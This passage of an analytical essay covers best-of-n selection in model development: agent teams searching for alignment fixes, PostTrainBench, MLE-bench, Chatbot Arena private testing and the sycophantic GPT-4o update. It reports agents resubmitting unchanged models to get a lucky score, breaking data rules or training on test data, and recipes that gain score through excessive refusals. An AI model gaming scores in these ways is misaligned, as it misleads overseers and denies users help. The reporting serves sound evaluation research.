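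None of these studies used enough candidates to show whether a language-model judge has a peak like the one Gao and colleagues found.

### From answers to sweeps

A sweep of 64 runs is far smaller than the experiments with thousands of answers, so it is less likely to pass the point where true quality peaks. Luck also weakens the selection. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas luck makes up more than half of the score variance in the running example. But a small sweep is safe only if the faults that the grader scores highest are rare. If 1% of runs have a fault like the one in the table, 64 runs are far too many.

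Five rounds in the running example allow up to 15.9 nats, compared with 10 nats for the best of 60,000 answers. The higher figure doesn't mean that five rounds would do more harm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

A sweep picks one run for all prompts, so it can't exploit a different grader mistake on each prompt as best-of-n can. Grader mistakes that raise a run's score on only a few prompts have little effect on which run is picked, so selection exploits the grader's flaws less than it does in best-of-n.

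It also makes the outcome harder to predict, because the smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a weak grader picked "A sponge." With 100 to 1,000, it picked an answer about a tornado, and with 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge answer. A developer who runs one sweep gets one such outcome, not the average. In the table's 1% case, the expected quality of 0.51 at n = 64 means about 47% of sweeps end with a worthless model and the rest with an excellent one.

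If a grader's independent error has a standard deviation of 10 points per answer, averaging scores over 200 items cuts it to 0.7 but leaves the error from lasting habits. Averaging also breaks most ties. A judge that is poor at ranking answers to one prompt may therefore still rank models well, and Landesberg notes that overall agreement can be a suitable measure for that purpose.

However, averaging also shrinks differences in quality that are specific to single answers. The result of a sweep depends on how much the runs still differ in quality after averaging, compared with how much they still differ in grader error, and experiments on answers don't measure that ratio.

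If the judge overrates every run by the same amount, choosing among them can neither worsen nor remove the error they share.

Different recipes may make grader error larger as well as more varied. Gao and colleagues trained their graders on answers from a fixed model and tested them on answers of the same kind, as did Aouad and colleagues. A new recipe can produce answers unlike any in the grader's training data, and Gao and colleagues blame such answers for the decline. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, so their curves may not hold for more capable models. It is unknown whether these effects outweigh the ones that make a sweep safer.

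A developer could measure the effect directly by having people carefully review all N runs in a finished sweep. Rank the runs by grader score from lowest to highest, and let T₍ᵢ₎ be the reviewed quality of the run in position i. The average quality of the winner over all possible smaller sweeps of k runs is

Σ [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)] T₍ᵢ₎

where the sum runs from i = k to N, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used this kind of average to draw their curves. With 64 runs, the top scorer gets a weight of k/64, so the estimate is most useful for small k. At k = 64 it depends on a single run, and it gives no information about larger sweeps.

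## Automated research systems that pick the best of hundreds of runs

AI agents can now propose training recipes, run them and read the scores with little human help, so comparing hundreds of runs has become cheap. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe teams of Claude agents that did this for ten alignment failures, at about $4 an hour per agent. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is a retitled version of their August study for the AI company Anthropic.

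### How the agents searched

For each failure, the researchers chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that still had plenty of room to improve. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each iteration, an agent read the earlier results, proposed a recipe and described it in writing before seeing its score. A monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator.

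The evaluator used three to five benchmarks, with about 200 test examples each on average. For each benchmark it calculated the headroom closed, which is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that training removed:

c = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these values. A recipe that left any benchmark at or below its starting level scored zero, so an agent could not win by improving on one benchmark alone. All five agents could see the scores and code of every earlier recipe on a shared leaderboard and forum, and could copy and extend those recipes.

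A capability filter tested each model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. It disqualified a recipe if the model's 95% interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the untrained model's interval.

| Alignment failure | Recipes proposed | Headroom closed by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% |
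| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

The failures differed in difficulty, since the search with the fewest recipes reached the highest score and the one with the most recipes reached the lowest.

### The strength of picking the best of 150

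For 150 independent recipes, the single-sweep formulas give 4.0 nats of selection pressure and an expected best score 2.65 standard deviations above the average. They give 2.8 nats and 2.2 standard deviations for the smallest search, which had 44 recipes, and 4.4 nats and 2.8 standard deviations for the largest, which had 221.

Chen and colleagues warn that choosing a winner this way biases its score upward, but luck probably explains only a small part of most winners' gains. Suppose there are four benchmarks with 200 right-or-wrong items each, and every recipe raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, closing 40% of the headroom. If luck were independent between recipes, the best of 150 would appear to close about 49%. The real inflation may be smaller, because all recipes are tested on the same items. An error of this size would matter for the sycophancy winner, which closed 26% of the headroom,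 but much less for the deception winner, which closed 82%.

The number of recipes also affects the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best recipe beat the best human idea on all seven. But no failure had more than seven human ideas, and the people could not revise them after seeing scores. Even if human and agent recipes were equally good on average and equally varied, the best of 150 agent recipes would be expected to beat the best of seven human ones by 1.3 standard deviations. For similar reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

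The formulas also assume that all recipes come from one fixed distribution, but these agents reacted to each other's results. This made their recipes more alike, so they counted as fewer independent candidates. For sycophancy, 98% of recipes used the same basic training method. In a separate jailbreak experiment, the researchers sorted recipes into eight families. By the second half of the search, the recipes were only as varied as if they had been split evenly among about 1.3 families.

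Building on the leader has the opposite effect, because it shifts the distribution that later recipes come from. If all five agents had started each of 30 rounds from the previous round's winner, the totals under ideal conditions would be 24 nats and 35 standard deviations. Real searches cannot come close to that, since no recipe can close more than 100% of the headroom. The factor-of-n cap still applies to the final choice among the 150 finished recipes, but it does not cover the influence that earlier scores have already had on most of them.

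It is unclear how much the agents gained by building on one another. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a search. Independent draws could produce a similar curve, because the best of 38 has about 81% of the expected lead over the average draw that the best of 150 has. When the researchers removed the forum from the sycophancy search, the best of the first 150 scored recipes closed 17.1% of the headroom instead of 23.3%. However, they ran each version only once, and repeated searches differed by more than those 6.2 percentage points.

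### Tests that played no part in the search

For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. It used new scenarios, a different dataset or a different task format, so it could expose both luck and errors specific to the visible benchmarks. The top recipe on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

The researchers then used scores on the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading recipes to report, which made that benchmark part of the selection. They tested the chosen recipes independently with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both. The chosen recipes did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. Their gains also held on models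 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Each larger model had to be trained separately from a different starting model, so an accident of one training run cannot explain the gains.

These results compare the winner with a model that had no safety training from the agents, so they don't show whether the winner was better than an ordinary recipe from the same search. An appendix compares recipes from different positions on the leaderboard for two failures, excluding recipes that failed the capability filter or scored zero.

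| Recipe | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

(Lower scores are safer. Each score comes from 100 conversations of three turns.)

An average recipe achieved nearly all of the winner's improvement. For prompt injection, the middle recipe lowered the score by 6.2 points and the winner lowered it by 6.6. For deception, the winner scored slightly worse than the middle recipe, although given the uncertainty it could be up to about 0.6 points better.

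This suggests that picking the top scorer added little in these two searches. The scores could still have been useful, since recipes near the bottom were much worse and the middle recipe may itself have built on earlier high scorers. The top scores could have differed mainly because of luck or benchmark quirks, or the audit may not distinguish well between good recipes. Chen and colleagues treat the question as open because they tested only four recipes per failure.

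### Climbing a single benchmark

Improvements transferred much less well to other benchmarks when the agents optimized one benchmark instead of several. One team worked only on a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the headroom there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, its winner closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the headroom.

The researchers repeated the test with three jailbreak teams of eight agents, each team optimizing a different benchmark. Together the teams trained and scored 453 recipes. The median agent's best recipe closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the headroom on the three benchmarks. The researchers then scored each team's winning recipe on three tests the team had not optimized, two of them jailbreak benchmarks and one a check that the model still answers harmless requests. For all three teams, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to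 1.

The recipes may have made real progress on the kind of attack in that one benchmark, which would carry over to new items of the same kind. For a developer who wants general resistance to jailbreaks, that progress still counts as grader error.

Some of the apparent gains came from refusing more requests. On two of the benchmarks, recipes that failed a separate check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% and 95.2% of the headroom on average, while recipes that passed closed 28.6% and 43.1%. Without the check, picking the highest score would have strongly favored models that refuse harmless requests.

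### Winners at the edge of the filter

A filter also has measurement error, and selection can favor recipes that only just pass. The agents' winning recipes lowered scores on the instruction-following test for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although Anthropic announced that the fixes improved benchmark scores without degrading capabilities. If training had no effect on this ability and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 tries.

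The filter let these recipes through because it used only 200 instruction-following prompts, so a model usually passes unless its score drops by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing the filter rules out a collapse in capabilities but does not show that they are unchanged. The first version of their abstract echoed the announcement's wording in one place, but the later version consistently says "largely preserving" general capability.

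Two larger searches show the same problem with refusals. Twelve agents spent a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve on a 72-billion-parameter model. This time the grader was Petri, which scored ten kinds of safety together. A filter rejected models that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original model did.

On the smaller model, the highest-scoring recipe reached 48.0 but failed the refusal check, and the best recipe that passed scored 21.6. That recipe's average refusal rating was 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly above the limit of 1.024. It passed because its 95% interval just reached the limit. On the larger model, the best passing recipe's average was also above the limit, and its interval extended only 0.001 below it.

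The excess was tiny in both cases, and the filter stopped recipes that refused far more often. Still, both winners were at the edge of what the filter allowed. This is likely whenever more refusals raise the safety score, because picking the highest score then favors models near the limit and models whose refusal rating happened to come out low. A developer can reduce the effect by retesting the leading candidates on fresh harmless requests before choosing one.

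### Resubmitting a model for a better score

A monitor reviewed 1,601 recipes and flagged 39 as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The other cases mostly involved breaking or evading the rules on training data.

Resubmitting the same model and keeping its highest score selects only for luck, because the model's weights don't change. The highest of five scores is expected to exceed their average by 1.16 standard deviations of the scoring noise. One of the 39 resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, with a recipe that was already effective. None became the reported recipe for the failure it targeted.

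The practice can mislead a search even when it does not produce the winner, because other agents may build on a recipe with an inflated score. Keeping a model's average score instead of its highest would remove the incentive. Averaging would not prevent inflated scores when agents honestly submit many nearly identical recipes, because each recipe gets its own chance at a favorable score.

### Fine-tuning agents without a measured gap

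*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a more open task. Each agent received a base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one GPU, and submitted one trained model at the end. The test covered four base models and seven benchmarks.

Agents often wrote several versions of their training script. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between three and more than eight versions per task, while GPT-5.3 Codex usually wrote one or two. In one published log, Claude Opus 4.5 tested successive models on 150 programming problems. They scored 28.7% and then 37.3%, and it submitted the second. The main results cover only the submitted models, so they don't show how much of a winning score came from choosing among versions.

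Results differed widely between repeated attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 23.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points across three attempts. On a test of calling software functions, it averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 17.8 points, so the best of three attempts would be expected to beat the average by about 15 points. Some of this variation may come from disqualifications, because attempts that broke the rules received the base model's score.

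A developer who picks the highest-scoring attempt without checking for rule-breaking could easily pick one that trained on the test. A language model judge flagged 12 of the 84 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 for such contamination, more than for any other agent. The March scores are out of date. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that improved on them by giving the agent's work more structure.

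### The selection gap on MLE-bench

Researchers have measured how much imperfect selection lowers agents' scores on MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent trains many models, scores them on validation data and submits one. Most of the models are not fine-tuned language models, but selection works the same way.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final model by hidden test score instead of validation score raised the share of medal-winning attempts by 9 to 13 percentage points. Better validation could not achieve all of that gain, because choosing by test score also selects for luck on the test.

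In the earlier systems, agents reported their own validation scores, and different candidates could use different random splits of the data. Luck in the choice of validation items was then largely specific to each candidate, so it affected their ranking. Some agents also had bugs in their scoring code, and in one case a bug produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data.

AIRA2 changed how candidates get their scores. It splits the labeled data once, using 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% for the final choice. Agents never see the labels in the last two parts, and a separate program calculates every score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured results by the share of human competitors that the agent beat. The new procedure raised that share by 13.0 percentage points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. Without it, performance stopped improving between 24 and 72 hours.

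Making the final choice with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as using separate data, and test performance kept rising over 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent scoring, rather than agents overfitting the validation items, had caused most of the earlier decline. The experiment removed the whole procedure at once, so it does not separate the effect of hidden labels from that of a fixed split. AIRA2's choices still scored about four points below the best available ones.

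The study also compared building on earlier results with independent attempts. With eight GPUs, agents that built on earlier candidates beat 71.8% of human competitors after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. Agents that started from scratch each time beat 64.0% and 65.2%. The difference at 72 hours is about twice its standard error, which is some evidence that repeated rounds of selection can keep making progress after the gains from a single pool of independent attempts have leveled off.

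In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) did not find a clear advantage to building on earlier attempts. They gave agents 24 hours on one GPU and compared independent attempts with three ways of building on earlier ones. The largest difference favored building on earlier attempts by 2.7 percentile points (95% interval −1.4 to 6.6).

Independent attempts had the largest selection gap. The submission with the best validation score was 6.8 points worse than the best one available, compared with 1.9 points when a single agent worked continuously. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest the single agent chose better because it reused the same validation code throughout. Adding agents improved the best candidate but did not clearly improve the one they picked.

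| Agents on each task | Chosen submission | Best available submission | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Three working independently | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three that exchange messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

(Percentage of human competitors beaten, averaged over a smaller set of 14 tasks.)

The intervals for these averages are several points wide, so only the poor result for agents that exchange messages stands out. A developer who pays for more runs may therefore waste the extra candidates unless all the runs go through the same scoring procedure.

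### Limiting what agents learn from validation

Reusing a validation set may cause less overfitting than the worst case allows because good strategies can be described briefly. If a few words can describe a strategy, it can't contain much information about particular validation items. Bertran and colleagues tested this idea on research agents.

The argument works by counting. Suppose a model depends on the validation set only through a message from a fixed list of M possible messages. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the validation error of every model that any message could produce is within

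√[ln(2M/δ) / (2m)]

of its true error, where m is the number of validation items and errors lie between 0 and 1. For messages of up to 32 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the margin at 95% confidence is about 20 points with 5,000 items and 6 points with 50,000. These margins are loose because they count every possible string of tokens, including nonsense.

To test the idea, Bertran and colleagues had a Claude agent search for good models on eight datasets, covering tasks from classifying census records to training language models. Whenever the agent found a new best model, they condensed its strategy into a short prompt. They then gave a fresh agent only that prompt and the training data. With 32-token prompts, the fresh agents came within 5% of the original validation result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. One language-model strategy with about 30 design choices still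 worked when condensed to 16 tokens, but not to 8.

In a second experiment, the searching agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. If it can submit up to 50 models and beat the best so far at most seven times, there are about 14 million possible sequences of yes-or-no answers up to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 items, the 95% margin for the final model is 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 points for 50 models fixed in advance. With the 200 items in the running example, the margin would be 23.5 points, too wide to confirm most improvements.

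On all eight datasets, the agents did at least as well with these yes-or-no answers as with exact scores. Developers may therefore be able to hide exact scores from research agents with little loss in performance, and get a stronger guarantee.

Bertran and colleagues also checked that their method could detect overfitting. They gave agents direct access to validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and also failed on 6 of the other 64.

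The validation sets in these experiments had at least 5,000 items, so chance had little effect on the scores. If a model has 90% accuracy, its score on 5,000 items has a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points due to chance. Scores on safety benchmarks with 200 items vary much more.

Short strategies also don't protect against grader error. The strategy "Refuse anything that looks risky" is five words long, but if a judge rewards refusals, a fresh agent could follow it and reproduce both the high score and the excessive refusals.

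## How developers choose among model versions before release

When a company releases a model, outsiders usually see only the version it chose. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted some of the versions that companies tested privately on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models.

The grader on this site is a crowd of human voters, not an automated scorer. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into a score R for each model, so that

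P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes. Such a lead can come from luck in who votes and what they ask, or from grader error, where voters consistently prefer something the developer does not want to provide, such as flattery.

### Private tests before the release of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena lets companies privately test unreleased models under invented names. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons from the site and asked the models which company had trained them. On the main leaderboard, they identified 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. They could not identify the makers of another 14, so the counts may be too low.

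Meta tested private variants shortly before it released Llama 4. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a provider tested 27 private variants before making one model public in second place on the leaderboard. Choosing one of 27 variants applies at most ln 27, or about 3.3 nats, of selection pressure. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they could not tell how far the winner led or how much leaderboard votes influenced Meta's choice.

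Meta had also adapted the listed version of Llama 4 to human preferences. LMArena, which operates the site, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer and that LMArena would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard separately. The high ranking may therefore be due as much to training as to the choice among versions.

Private tests can help with training too, because developers receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Using a fixed training budget, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this result does not show what would happen on the live site, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a language model.

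### How much private testing can raise a score

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that privately tests several versions and publishes the best. With 20 versions of differing quality, the top score was about 50 points higher than without private testing. If scores are normally distributed, a gain that large requires a standard deviation of about 27 points between versions. The researchers assumed this spread instead of measuring it. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* criticized an earlier plot, which showed a gain of about 100 points, for the same reason.

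If all the versions are equally good, the whole gain is luck. Singh and colleagues estimate that a score based on v votes has a standard deviation from luck of

347.4 / √v

LMArena's critics calculate that picking the highest scorer among 50 identical versions, with 3,000 votes each, gains 17.7 points. The exact expected maximum is about 14 points, and LMArena's simulation gave about 11, so the two sides roughly agree on how much luck adds to the score. They disagree about whether a gain from real differences between versions counts as a distortion. LMArena argues in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

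The following figures apply the normal model to 27 versions. The 20-point spread is an example that Singh and colleagues use, not a measurement.

| Votes per version | Standard deviation of lasting differences | Expected lead | Lasting part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 46 | 35 | 11 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

(All figures except the votes are in Arena points.)

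LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but the lasting part of the gain still combines real quality with the voters' tastes, and neither side's calculation separates the two. If tastes unrelated to quality caused a quarter of the lasting variance, 9 or 10 of the 38 points in the last row would be grader error.

### Two tests on the live site

Singh and colleagues also submitted pairs of models to the site. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. If the published ranges are 95% intervals, the chance variation in each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. The 17-point gap is not unusual, and LMArena points out that the intervals overlap. Even so, a developer that published only the higher score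 would have gained four places.

The other pair consisted of two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that Cohere had considered as final candidates. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, which suggests a real difference. After removing the variation due to chance, it implies a standard deviation of roughly 24 points between versions, close to what the simulation requires. But this estimate comes from a single pair, which the researchers chose because the two versions had different strengths.

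Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs the leaderboard.

### Later changes to the leaderboard's rules

Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena replied that its policy already let any developer test private versions. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

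LMArena eventually adopted a broader rule. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), since September 18, 2025 any model tested anonymously before release gets a "preliminary" label until it has enough fresh votes.

The operator, now called Arena, also tightened the rules for models that appear on the leaderboard before public release. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

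These rules deal with luck and substituted models, but they do not limit how many versions a developer can compare. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, allows developers to test multiple private versions "subject to our system's constraints", with the results sent only to the developer. It does not require anyone to publish how many versions a developer tested before a release. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* gives only a site-wide total of more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

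### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on April 25, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to release the update.

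OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. For one update, the candidate changes included better use of user feedback, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially thought that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

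Before launch, the combined model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. A small share of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions in ordinary use, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI had only the testers' impressions as a reason to hold back the update, and it launched because users had responded well.

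### Separating the training reward from the release decision

The sycophancy itself probably came from training. OpenAI had added a reward to its reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it notes can favor agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the company's early diagnosis, and it did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

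The final decision was whether to launch the update or keep the existing model. A choice between two models can apply at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of selection pressure. This one determined which model users got, but could not make either model more sycophantic.

OpenAI's earlier choices among training changes may have involved more selection. If a developer accepts or rejects each of k changes separately, there are 2ᵏ possible combined models, and the cap is k ln 2 nats. Ten changes give 1,024 possible models and a cap of 6.9 nats. OpenAI does not disclose how many changes or complete models it compared, so outsiders cannot calculate the cap for this update. Testing each change separately cannot show how the changes will interact.

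The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' approval. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training on thumbs ratings made the model more flattering, users in the trial could easily have favored it for the same reason. A larger trial would have reduced random error but not this bias.

The expert testers provided a more independent check. Their unease was justified, but one case judged in hindsight does not show how often such impressions are right.

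OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training techniques and to the model's standing instructions. Its longer account promised to add sycophancy tests to the deployment process and give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliable behavior, even if A/B tests look good. For some updates, it planned an optional early trial in which volunteers would give direct feedback.

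When a test can block a model's release, developers who keep revising the model until it passes may hide the problem the test was meant to detect instead of fixing it.

### Open reports that give a count

Developers of open models have published more detail. For the 32-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3*, the developers compared four learning rates in the supervised stage, where the model learns from example answers. They did the four runs in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.

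An earlier report in the series, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), describes training the same stage of a 32-billion-parameter model at five learning rates, with a second seed for the best one. The developers then evaluated the final model on tests they had kept out of development.

| Choice | Candidates | Cap, ln n (nats) | KL formula (nats) | Expected lead (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
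| *Olmo 3*, supervised stage | 4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, supervised stage | up to 6 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Meta's private models on the main Arena leaderboard | at least 27 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

(The last two columns assume independent candidates, and the last also assumes normally distributed scores. The figures for Meta use 27 candidates.)

The figures for the Olmo models cover only one stage. The *Olmo 3* developers developed their training recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the four do not include those earlier comparisons. They also compared different settings in later stages. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think.

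Developers can average the weights of several candidates instead of keeping one. For the *Olmo 3* base model, two runs of a late training stage scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a group of mathematics tests, and the model made by averaging their weights scored 69.7, more than either run. But a developer who decides whether to use the merged model after seeing the scores is still choosing the best of several candidates, with three to choose from instead of two.

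*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a similar comparison during pretraining. The developers merged checkpoints over three spans of training, and the best merge beat the ordinary checkpoint by 2 to 4 points on average across 12 benchmarks. The gap had almost disappeared by the end of training. Picking the best of three merges also slightly inflates their measured lead, an effect known as the winner's curse.

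The *Olmo 3* developers did not use four of their benchmarks until they had released the base model. On the mathematics tests that guided development, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 61.9 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.0. On the unused mathematics test, their model scored 29.6 and Llama scored 40.3. The developers may have chosen training data that suited the development tests, or the unused test may require different skills. Choosing among a few final runs is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

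Their tests on long documents showed no such reversal. At the longest length, the model scored 79.7 on the test that guided development, compared with 80.7 for Qwen 2.5 32B. On the held-out test, it scored 43.2, compared with 41.7 for Qwen. The two tests overlap somewhat, so the held-out test is not fully independent.

### When the number of candidates is unknown

If a developer publishes the winner's score but not the number of candidates, outsiders cannot estimate the selection pressure behind the release. That pressure is at most 0.7 nats when the developer picks between two models and at most 5.3 nats when it picks among 200. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the winner's expected lead over the mean is 0.56 standard deviations with two candidates and 2.75 with 200.

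OpenAI publishes system cards that describe its safety tests for major launches. Even detailed test results do not show how much selection took place unless the developer also gives the number of versions it compared and the scores it used to choose. A developer could publish every candidate's score without releasing the rejected models. Outsiders could then calculate the cap on selection pressure and see how far the winner led. If they also knew the number of test items or votes, they could estimate how much of that lead was luck.
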